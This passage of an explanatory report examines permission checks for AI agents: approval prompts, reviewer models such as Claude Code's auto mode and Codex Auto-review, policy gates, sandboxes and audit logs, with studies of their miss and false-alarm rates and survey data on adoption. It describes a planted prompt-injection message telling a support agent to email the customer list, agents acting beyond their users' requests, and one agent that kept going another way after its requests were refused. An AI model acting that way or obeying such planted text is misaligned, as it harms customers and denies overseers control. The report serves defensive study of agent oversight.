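OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a comparable feature called Auto-review. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and when it asks to go beyond the sandbox, Auto-review sends the request to a second model instead of the user. The sandbox's limits therefore largely determine which actions need review, while auto mode uses lists of tools and folders for this.

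### When a person approves

A customer now reports that a £400 sofa arrived with a broken frame. The refund is over the limit, so it needs Priya's approval. A button in the agent's own chat window would be weak evidence of that approval, because the payments service would have to rely on the agent's report that she clicked it. Kasselman and colleagues require the authorisation server, which issues the tokens, to turn her confirmation into a verifiable grant. The server could send a notification to her phone and issue the permission only after she accepts. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this doesn't fit well when the need for approval arises in the middle of a task.

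The refund issued should also match the one Priya saw. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP in which a separate program, never the agent, holds the payment credentials. That program carries out only the operation that matches the description the user approved.

An approval can also go out of date. Stripe keeps a request open for up to 14 days, and the shop might send a replacement sofa on the third day. If Priya approves the refund on the tenth, the customer gets both. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a similar case, in which a trading order waits in a queue while the agent's trading limit falls. He proposes giving each approval a version number and refusing the action if the agent's authority has changed by the time it would take effect. So far he has tested this only with a simulated broker. The shop could more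 simply check for a replacement just before it pays the refund.

### What the log keeps, and what undo can reverse

Kasselman and colleagues say a log must record at least the agent, the person it acted for, the tool and action it requested, the decision, the time and any later withdrawal of access. The log must also show whether anyone has tampered with it. The list doesn't include the customer's message or the model's instructions, so a log that meets this minimum could show that the agent refunded a lamp but not why.

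A company can relax its other checks on actions that can be undone. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review because the developer can reverse a bad edit, and Railway's 48-hour delay lets a customer recover a deleted database. The shop could hold refunds for an hour, which would give Priya time to cancel a mistaken one and would hardly bother the customer. Neither an undo nor a delay helps once customer data has left the company's systems.

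### Three requests, layer by layer

Suppose the shop has all of these checks. The customers with the broken lamp and the broken sofa each ask for a refund. A third message looks like an ordinary complaint but contains a planted instruction for the agent to export the customer list and email it to an "auditor".

| Layer | £40 refund | £400 refund | Planted export request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Permits refunds | Permits refunds | Permits reading orders |
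| Policy check | Allows it | Sends it to Priya | Refuses it |
| Sandbox | No effect | No effect | Not reached |
| Reviewer model | Allows it | Not used | Not reached |
| Person | Not asked | Approves or refuses | Not asked |
| Log | Records the refund | Records Priya's decision | Records the refusal |
| **Decided by** | **Reviewer model** | **Priya** | **Policy check** |

The 40-pound refund is within the limit and concerns the customer's own order, so the reviewer model makes the final decision. It should allow the refund because the customer reported the damage and asked for her money back. If she had only asked when the lamp would arrive, the reviewer should have refused it. A shop that didn't want to pay for a second model on small refunds could leave the decision to the policy check.

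The agent's request to refund 400 pounds goes to Priya with the order and the customer's photograph. If she approves it, the authorisation server issues a token that the agent can use only to refund 400 pounds on that order.

The planted line may well fool the model, but the policy check still refuses the export because no rule permits it. If the agent tried to look up customers one at a time instead, the rule that limits it to this customer's orders would stop that too.

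The other layers matter if the shop has made a mistake in its rules. Suppose it forgot both the final refusal and the limit on look-ups. The token wouldn't help, because the agent's database login can read every order. A data-flow check could stop the email because the records belong to other people. A sandbox would stop a script from uploading the list, but not an email sent through the agent's normal mail tool, which the shop has deliberately connected to the outside world. The reviewer model might reject the email. If it didn't, the list would be sent, and the log would only record what had happened.

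### A permitted action can still be the wrong one

The customer with the lamp might have written, "It arrived cracked, can you sort this out?" The agent refunds her 40 pounds. The token is valid, the amount is under the limit, the order is hers, and a refund is a reasonable response to her complaint. But she wanted a replacement, and now has to order the lamp again.

In Wei and Xiong's example of the email to Alice, the mail service checks only that the token is valid, and nothing enforces the user's original request. Kasselman and colleagues' draft does not cover how a task is translated into permissions.

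Reviewer models at least try to infer what the user meant, which seems to be the hardest part of the review. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its reviewer had let through, the model had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. A developer who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

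The support agent could have sent one message asking the customer whether she wanted a refund or a new lamp. But an agent that asked about every ambiguous request would soon be as tiresome as the approval prompts that auto mode was built to replace.

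## Do the checks work, and what do they cost?

People who supervise agents approve almost everything, including commands that would do serious damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor swapped the text of one approval prompt for a clearly dangerous command and recorded the answer. (The command never ran.)

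The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer model blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The model blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only six that the model had allowed. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat.

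### Why people click approve

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they do object when they have something worth reading.

Many users no longer see the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any command, and many more allow any Python program, which is nearly as permissive. For these users, a reviewer model does not replace an existing check.

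Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Just under half of the 107 said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the point of using an agent. Another said that with three hours left before a deadline, they wouldn't read anything and would test the result later.

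Three-quarters of the volunteers said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But they were describing their own habits, and people probably overstate how careful they are.

Refusing a request doesn't always settle the matter either. After one interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, the agent stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the earlier refusals.

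Anthropic's experiment has limits. The company tested its own product and published the result in the post announcing it as the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose from a deleted folder, and an engineer looking after a live database would presumably read more closely. The post doesn't give the number of harmless commands the reviewer blocked in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, a person would have to do several times better than these testers to match the reviewer on such blatantly harmful commands.

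Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

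### Rules that people write in advance

If approval prompts wear people out, they could instead set the agent's permissions once, before it starts. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no professional software background. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading recent bank transactions.

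One group approved or refused every action. In another, a model allowed some actions and sent the rest to the person. People in the last group set four rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, for sending or publishing, for deleting, and for private information.

| | Person decides every action | Model decides or asks | Person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
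| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time deciding, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The rules blocked the least overreach, mainly because people used them to put off deciding. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so most of the overreach came back to them as prompts, and they approved two-thirds of it. People had approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. After correction for multiple comparisons, the gap with the group that decided every action remained statistically reliable, but the gap with the model-review group didn't.

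In the model-review group, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. A reviewer that refers doubtful actions to a person therefore gives no more protection than that person does. Auto mode at first sends its refusals back to the agent rather than to a person.

Yan's participants blocked far more than Anthropic's testers did. In Yan's study, participants saw at most 18 prompts, more than a third of the actions were overreach, and each prompt described the action in plain words instead of showing a command. Any of these could explain the difference. The harm was also milder, and some people may have wanted the insurance.

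### How often reviewer models get it wrong

A check's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by its own staff, and a miss rate of 17% on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped.

The sample has only 52 cases, so even if they had been drawn at random, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. But they came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed.

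An independent test the following month, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), gave much worse results. It used 128 requests for routine software operations, written to make the user's aim clear but leave the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk vague. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the out-of-scope actions, counting edits inside the project folder, which skip the review. On the 160 actions the reviewer judged, it missed 70.3% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones.

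Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to the different workload and don't regard the two results as contradictory. In one of the benchmark's tasks, for example, a user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose. The answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, so deleting a colleague's counts as out of scope, although nothing in the request rules it out.

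In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same benchmark on three products in the autumn. The reviewers missed 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Alibaba's Qwen Code and 93% in OpenAI's Codex. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the agent had broken appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read, so a careful human reviewer with the same information would also have had to guess.

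The researchers then added a statement of scope to each request, for example that the agent may delete only development files that belong to Alex and to the login component, and showed the reviewers the same actions again. Misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex, and false alarms fell to 2–3%. When the agents themselves received the statement at the start, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs.

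A stronger reviewer model helped much less. Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more with one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict on any request that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its false alarms on 224 legitimate actions rose from 23 to 134.

Even a clear rule doesn't help if the reviewer gives it too little weight. In one set of Codex decisions, the reviewer recognised that 30 medium-risk actions had little authorisation and still approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

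Users would have to write these statements themselves, whereas Yang and colleagues took theirs from the answer key, so they were always correct and complete. The samples are also small, and the same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses on three separate passes. But *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models built to apply written rules. One such model caught 86.4% of violations when it had only definitions and 98.5% when it also had examples, and its false alarms fell from 1.1% to 0.4%.

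### Tests with attackers

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened auto mode's reviewer, and kept others back for a second test. The reviewer's miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

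| Test of Claude Code's reviewer | Dangerous or out-of-scope actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real cases, March | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, vague requests, actions the reviewer saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Anthropic, planted commands, August | 11% of 1,053 | Not given |
| Apollo Research, synthetic attacks, after changes | 7% | Not given |
| Yang and colleagues, vague requests, autumn | 54% of 24 | 37% of 52 |
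| Yang and colleagues, scope stated | 8% of 24 | 2% |

The reviewer performs best when an action is clearly dangerous no matter who asked for it, and worst when the danger depends on something the user didn't say. To judge which of these figures applies to it, a company can look at how its staff write requests.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test prompt injection with 72 planted attacks, each tried ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so auto mode's reviewer had few attacks to stop. A reviewer's effect is easier to see in Codex, where attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's reviewer on. OpenAI released a new version of that reviewer shortly before Anthropic published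 the results. Willison, who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security for 2026, wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic's result but wanted more independent confirmation.

### Judging a command by its effects

A reviewer that reads only a command can't always predict what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard command for clearing out temporary files before rebuilding a program. The command does this in one project, but another project's settings make it delete the source code and its history.

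The Caper system first runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it changed, which secrets it read and which connections it attempted. A reviewer model receives a short report of these effects. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes; otherwise, it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

In 102 tasks where an innocent-looking tool hid a destructive action, auto mode allowed harm in 62.7% and Caper in 7.8%. Caper blocked 1.0% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. Without the report of effects, the same reviewer blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks because it could not tell them from the dangerous ones.

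Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the reviewer in both systems, so their auto mode figure doesn't measure Anthropic's product as its customers use it. Their method also works only when the effects stay inside the sandbox. It suits a coding agent much better than the refund agent, since nobody can try out a payment and then take it back.

### Ten dangerous calls in 10,000

A check with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong most of the times it blocks something. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls, ten of which are dangerous. A check with a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate would block about eight of the dangerous calls and about 40 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be correct.

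If *d* is the share of calls that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

*d*(1 − *m*) / [*d*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *d*)*f*].

The answer depends heavily on *d*, which Anthropic's figures don't include.

| Dangerous calls in 10,000 | Correct blocks | Mistaken blocks | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 40 | 2% |
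| 10 | 8 | 40 | 17% |
| 100 | 83 | 40 | 68% |

Auto mode has two stages because the first alone would block too many harmless calls. On its own, the fast first stage missed only 6.6% of the real cases but raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary calls. In the same example, it would catch nine of the ten dangerous calls and block about 850 harmless ones. Adding the second stage would unblock about 810 of those harmless calls but let through about one more dangerous call.

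Forty mistaken blocks matter little if the agent can try something else, and Anthropic says it usually needs only one retry. They would matter more if a person had to review each one, because a reviewer who found that five out of six warnings were false would soon approve the correct one too.

The payroll company Gusto found that about 10% of its sessions since mid-May included a refusal, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is effective. The number of refusals isn't enough to establish that, because at these rates most of them could be mistakes. Someone would have to review the refused actions and count how many were dangerous.

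The damage from the one or two dangerous calls that get through is harder to estimate. They might overwrite a file that the developer can restore in a minute, or they might delete a customer database.

### What policy checks stop, and what they break

Researchers usually test policy checks on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in an office, a bank, a travel service and Slack, with planted attacks. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded on this benchmark to 1.0%, and agents using it completed only slightly fewer tasks when nobody attacked. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), they completed 76.3% of tasks with Progent and 79.4% without it. Under attack, they completed 61.3% with Progent and 54.0% without it, presumably because fewer of them followed the attacker's instructions.

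Shi and colleagues got these results while automatically approving every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the rules and each expansion of permissions, no attack succeeded. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent cut the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

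The main tests used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, which is also no longer recent, only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. As models get better at resisting planted text, a check has fewer attacks left to stop, and the tasks lost to it become harder to justify by attack counts alone.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent completely, then testing whether the rules would permit any sequence of calls that achieves the attacker's goal. The system, built mostly by researchers at Google, generates rules for each task that can depend on what the agent has already done. For instance, an agent asked to refund a payment must first read the list of transactions, and may then send money only to a sender on that list and only in the amount received.

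These rules made 93–95% of the attacks on AgentDojo impossible, depending on the model. A simple list of permitted tools ruled out 83–87%. With the rules in place, the agents also completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks. In one failure, the rule required the hotel name "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

Sapien did less well on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks across 32 applications, ruling out 64.6% of attacks on the full set, while the list of permitted tools ruled out 32.4%. The researchers had designed these attacks to use tools that the task itself needs. In one, an agent has to summarise interview feedback, and the attacker wants it to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent must be able to write the summary, and a fixed rule can't distinguish an honest summary from a false one. On both benchmarks, more than 80% of the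 attacks that Sapien failed to rule out depended on meaning in this way.

Stricter checks block more legitimate work. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (2026) tests a gateway that scores each request for risk and refuses those above a threshold. At the strictest setting, it stopped 99.9% of adversarial requests but also refused 89.9% of legitimate ones. At the setting the researchers chose, it stopped 74.6% and refused 4.7%. If ten in every 10,000 requests were adversarial, the gateway would still refuse about 470 legitimate requests at that setting while stopping seven or eight adversarial ones.

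The same gateway did better on AgentDojo, where it also checked who would receive a message or payment. When the researchers replayed the benchmark's model solutions, the gateway allowed 91 of the 97 tasks and blocked 88.9% of the attacker goals they could test. Five of the six blocked tasks required the agent to invite someone to Slack using an email address from a web page. An attacker could also have put an address there, so blocking these tasks wasn't unreasonable, but it did stop the agent from doing what the user asked.

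*CT0* (2026) has the starkest example of how attack figures alone can lead a buyer to choose the wrong guard. A guard that matched fixed text patterns stopped all 64 attacks, but the number of tasks the agent completed in those runs fell from 42 to 18. A guard based on the paper's own model let two attacks through, but in runs without an attack it lost only one of the 23 tasks that the agent completed unguarded.

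### Time, computing and lost work

Tiffany and colleagues found that applying a fixed rule took less than a thousandth of a second per check when no model was involved. Writing the rules takes longer. On Toolathlon, the average task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without, mostly because a model had to write new rules for each task. The delay was proportionally much larger on AgentDojo's short tasks, where averages rose from 12–62 seconds to 66–144. A shop that writes its refund rules once avoids this delay, which is a good reason to give an agent one narrow job.

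A reviewer model adds a delay at each decision. In Wu and colleagues' tests, Caper's reviewer typically took about three seconds, and running the command in the sandbox first added another half second if the reviewer approved it. Model fees were 1.9 cents per task, compared with 1.7 cents for the same reviewer without the report of effects. Anthropic describes auto mode's extra computing as small and has stopped charging most subscribers for it.

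Lost work is probably the checks' largest drawback, at least on risky jobs. Wu and colleagues also used a benchmark of 682 software tasks, each with a built-in hazard. With no approval step, the agent caused the harm in 19.7% of tasks and finished safely in 57.4%. A rule-based checker reduced the harm to 15.0%, but safe completions fell to 47.9%. The checker therefore prevented about five harmful outcomes per hundred tasks and lost about ten safe completions, while Caper prevented 13 harmful outcomes and lost nine safe completions. Ordinary work contains fewer hazards, so a company would see less harm prevented and less work lost.

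A mistaken refusal does less harm when the agent has another way to finish the task. With Sapien's rules, agents on Toolathlon recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, 11 of the 20 task runs with a refusal failed, usually because the rule had blocked the one payment or email the task was about.

A reviewer model does save people the time they would spend approving commands. Anthropic reports that among its business customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes proposed for merging into a project). But these users chose to turn it on, and developers who already give agents long tasks have the most reason to do that, so they might have submitted more pull requests anyway. The figure also doesn't measure the size or quality of the pull requests. Anthropic could test the effect of auto mode by turning it on for randomly chosen teams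 and comparing how much of their code and other teams' code was still in use a few months later.

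## How widely are these checks used today?

Approval prompts are now normal in AI agents, and most coding agents also at least partly isolate the commands they run. Permissions tailored to a single task and complete records of what an agent did are much less common. During 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began shifting approvals from people to reviewer models, Anthropic by default and OpenAI as an option.

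People often confuse three figures: how many products offer a check, how many switch it on for new users, and how many of the companies that buy those products make their staff use it. These figures can differ a great deal.

### Frequent prompts or an opaque reviewer

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared five commercial agents with 21 research proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. The agents were the Claude chatbot, Anthropic's desktop agent Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. In late May and early June 2026, the researchers set permissions in each product and watched what the agent then did.

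They found that users mostly had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's chat mode prompted users to approve every action that had a permission setting, and they could not approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which works in a remote browser, had no permission settings at all. ChatGPT could open Gmail there without approval, although the same action needed approval in chat mode.

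The Claude chatbot let users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool. With "Needs approval" selected, it still created an email draft without asking, so none of the three settings guaranteed a prompt. The browser's console showed that the request carried a tag marking approval as unnecessary. In Claude Cowork, Michael and Roesner found no way within the app to withdraw an agent's access to a folder. A new session started without that access, but reopening the old session restored it.

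The reviewer model in Codex was more visible to users. It had its own switch in plain view and was off by default. But the switch applied to every tool in a session, so users couldn't let the reviewer handle routine web requests while still being prompted to approve deletions themselves.

Of the 21 research proposals, twelve reduced the user's work, for example by accepting rules in plain language or having a model predict them. Eleven expressed the rules in a precise formal notation, and twelve enforced them without relying on a model's judgement. None fully did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which most of the commercial agents allowed.

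Michael and Roesner couldn't inspect the commercial agents' code, and a hands-on test of five products can't show how often an agent skips a prompt. All five came from Anthropic and OpenAI, so the results may not apply to the agent platforms that Microsoft, Google and Amazon sell to businesses. Anthropic has also changed its defaults since the test.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI switch on

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026. On 22 October it announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. In August, Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to turn auto mode on themselves. Anthropic planned to change that within about a month, but in late October it was still promising Enterprise administrators an email before the switch.

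| Product | Who reviews risky actions by default | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on Pro, Max and Team plans | Reviewer model | 14 August 2026 |
| Most Claude apps on the same plans | Reviewer model | Late October 2026 |
| Claude Code on Enterprise plans | The user | Change planned, no date given |
| Codex | The user, when an action would leave the sandbox | Before Auto-review's release in April 2026 |

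People on those plans who had already chosen another setting keep it, although Anthropic may ask them once whether they want to switch to the new default. These users presumably include some who had turned permission checks off, and who have the most to gain from a reviewer. MongoDB had a similar problem when it changed its defaults and the old installations stayed open.

By June, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. The share who had written a standing rule to allow some commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

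A company's administrators can override these individual choices in Claude Code by setting one default for the whole organisation or disabling auto mode. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees.

OpenAI's defaults depend more on isolation. On a developer's own computer, Codex starts without network access and can write only to the current project's folder, according to OpenAI's documentation from mid-2026. In the cloud, it runs in an isolated container with its own files. The container can use the network while installing software, but by default goes offline before the agent starts work. OpenAI also removes any secrets the developer stored for the set-up, so the agent couldn't pick one up as PocketOS's agent did, unless somebody had left a copy in the code.

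By default, Codex requires the user's approval to go beyond the sandbox. Auto-review is the alternative, though OpenAI warns that it isn't a guarantee. A third setting, full access, removes the sandbox's limits on files and the network.

OpenAI configures Codex differently for its own staff. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes company settings that make the sandbox compulsory and turn on Auto-review. Codex can reach approved websites but needs permission for unfamiliar ones. Outside customers can use the same settings but have to set them up themselves.

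In August OpenAI also made some risky behaviour harder to trigger by accident. It removed a shortcut that ran Codex inside the sandbox without any prompts (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*). The help text never listed the shortcut, but developers had put it in many automated scripts because it was the easiest way to run the agent unattended. Another update stops Codex from using credentials in a code repository that the user hasn't marked as trusted (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*).

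### What open-source agents contain

Developers can also build on open-source projects, whose code shows which checks are available. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (Wei, 2026) examined 70 agent projects, all but three of them open source, from a list fixed in March 2026. AI agents helped find the relevant code, and researchers checked it before classifying each project. When people reviewed 15 of the projects again, they initially agreed on 94% of the entries.

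| Isolation | Share of projects | Audit record | Share of projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | None | 40% |
| Separate process | 45% | Basic text log | 35% |
| Container | 31% | Structured record of who did what and when | 20% |
| WebAssembly sandbox | 7% | Record that reveals tampering | 5% |

Most projects have some isolation, but the most common type, running commands in a separate process, is also the weakest. The process may have limits on its memory or running time, but it can usually still read any file its user can. Only 38% of projects used a container or WebAssembly, a format for running programs with tightly restricted access. An agent in one of the other projects could probably have found PocketOS's token.

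These percentages must be approximate, since 5% of 70 projects is 3.5. Wei also reports that 89% of projects combine isolation with structured safety controls, but that can't be right if 17% have no isolation, because the share could then be at most 83%. This makes it hard to rely on a related finding that every project with containers also had software for enforcing policies, compared with 23% of the rest.

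*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger sample of 157 open-source agents. In May 2026, each had at least 100 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects that interest them. Of the 148 agents that could run commands on the host computer, 93% had some form of approval or authorisation, 70% had a sandbox or similar isolation, and 66% had rules about permitted actions. Of the 155 that handled credentials, 64% had a way of managing secrets or removing them from logs and outputs.

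The 93% is a generous count because it includes software that requires a token to use its local API as well as software that asks a person before running a command. Dai and colleagues also recorded whether a control was present but didn't test whether it worked.

A control may protect one route and leave another open. In 152 of the projects, an agent could gain similar powers through several routes, such as a command line, a browser and a plug-in. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, has confirmation prompts for interactive use and removes secrets from its logs, but Dai and colleagues note that it too must apply its controls consistently across many routes. In another project, hexstrike-ai, they found an API route that gave access to the host's command line without a login.

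Of the 157 projects, 137 had ordinary software tests and 95 had security or safety tests, but only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks on the model. A developer who changes an agent that lacks these tests could weaken its defences without any test failing.

Neither study counts how many MCP servers require authentication, which is optional under the protocol. Both also weight every project equally, regardless of how many people use it. Anthropic's change to Claude Code's default probably affected more tool calls than a new safeguard in most of these projects would.

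### What companies enforce

In a survey published in October 2026, 70% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers said they now let AI take decisions and actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier (Zorz, 2026, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*). The survey came from Illumio, which sells software that limits how far an attacker can move through a network. Illumio presumably paid for it, though neither Zorz nor Lagonsin (2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*) says who did.

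The 70% may include organisations that replaced one check with another as well as those that removed a check without replacing it. A company whose developers moved from approval prompts to auto mode could truthfully say yes, and so could one that gave an agent access to its live systems and stopped watching it.

Most respondents (84%) said they had visibility into how AI accesses data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Rubrik's *As Agentic AI Adoption Climbs In Australia* (2026), a press release from another security company, gives a lower figure, 22%, for full visibility of the agents in an organisation. The three questions are different, and an organisation could know which agents it has without recording everything they do. Investigators would need that detailed record after an incident like the one at PocketOS.

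Only a quarter of Illumio's respondents named an explicit definition of permitted actions as one of their two main controls. It ranked last among the options, while instructions built into the AI, outside containment and human oversight ranked near the top. Other respondents' organisations might also have a strict list of permitted actions but consider two other controls more important. "Outside containment" also overlaps with an authorisation boundary, so some respondents may have counted their limits under that option.

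Even so, the low ranking is odd, because 69% of the same respondents said that limiting what AI can access matters more than trying to predict every threat. Raghu Nandakumara, an Illumio executive, says this is because it is hard to decide what a new agent should be allowed to do, and nobody wants to disrupt the work that made it useful. Companies therefore plan to tighten its permissions once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". His explanation helps to sell Illumio's products, but it is also consistent with the survey, in which 62% of respondents agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

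A second survey asked more directly about least privilege. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders at large organisations for Cequence, which sells protection for APIs and agents. *Survey finds AI access controls lag behind confidence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 33% of organisations limited their agents to the access they needed. Yet 94% were confident that their agents didn't have too much, according to SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026). Some of the organisations were still evaluating agents, so they may have had little to restrict yet.

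Organisations don't always enforce or audit their written policies. Check Point (2026), a security vendor, found that 64% of organisations had agents in pilot projects or production, and 12% had given agents privileged access to core systems. Only 14% had AI security policies that they both enforced and audited.

Companies that sell security products choose the survey questions and benefit from alarming results. The managers who answer have the opposite incentive, since few want to admit that they don't know what their agents can access. These biases could partly cancel out, but nobody can tell by how much without inspecting the organisations' systems. The surveys are better evidence of a gap between managers' confidence and their controls than of the exact share of companies with any one control.

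Some agents may be outside a company's controls because the people running those controls never approved them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit, found that 54% of organisations had between one and 100 unapproved agents. An administrator's settings for Claude Code, for example, don't restrict a different agent that an employee runs with a personal account.

### Ordinary, emerging and rare

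Approval prompts are the most firmly established check. They are common even in security teams, which might be expected to automate early. In a late-2025 survey of 1,540 security leaders and practitioners, reported in Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 70% said AI could act in their security operations with human approval, while 14% let it take some actions independently. That survey is a year old, and the practice may have loosened since. In Illumio's newer survey, 32% were comfortable letting AI run security investigations without human review, though they may not actually do so.

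Sandboxes are also common for coding agents, if weak forms of isolation count. There is less evidence on agents that answer customers or handle payments, because coding tools make up much of the open-source samples.

Reviewer models are emerging unusually quickly. Claude Code's reviewer was described in an engineering post in March and became the default on several plans in August. By comparison, Chrome's warning about unencrypted sites took about four years to go from option to default. But reviewers are still mainly a feature of Anthropic's and OpenAI's products, and many large companies have yet to decide whether to use them.

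Policy checks are at a similar stage for a different reason. Two-thirds of popular open-source agents that can run commands have some rules about permitted actions, so the technology is no longer unusual. As with APIs, the hard part is getting each company to write suitable rules and keep them up to date. Least privilege depends on the same work, and even the one-third in Cequence's survey may be too high.

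Basic logs are common, but few organisations could use their logs to reconstruct everything an agent did and prove that nobody had altered the logs. Permissions that change with each task are even rarer and are still mostly a subject of research.

The use of undo is the hardest to estimate because neither Wei nor Dai and colleagues counted it. Version control can undo most code edits, but nobody seems to have counted how many database, payment and booking services delay irreversible actions, as Railway now does.

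## What could make these checks expected without a law?

In December 2023 OpenAI published a paper with an early list of practices that people could expect of anyone who builds, deploys or uses an agent. In a talk, *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, the paper's lead author uses an invented example to explain why such a list might help (Shavit, 2024). A user asks an assistant to order a California roll from a local Japanese restaurant, and it buys a non-refundable $2,000 plane ticket from California to Japan. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable, the company that deployed it could have asked the user to confirm the payment, and the user could have withheld the card number. Since any of them could have prevented the loss, each can blame the others, and Shavit worries that nobody then fixes the problem.

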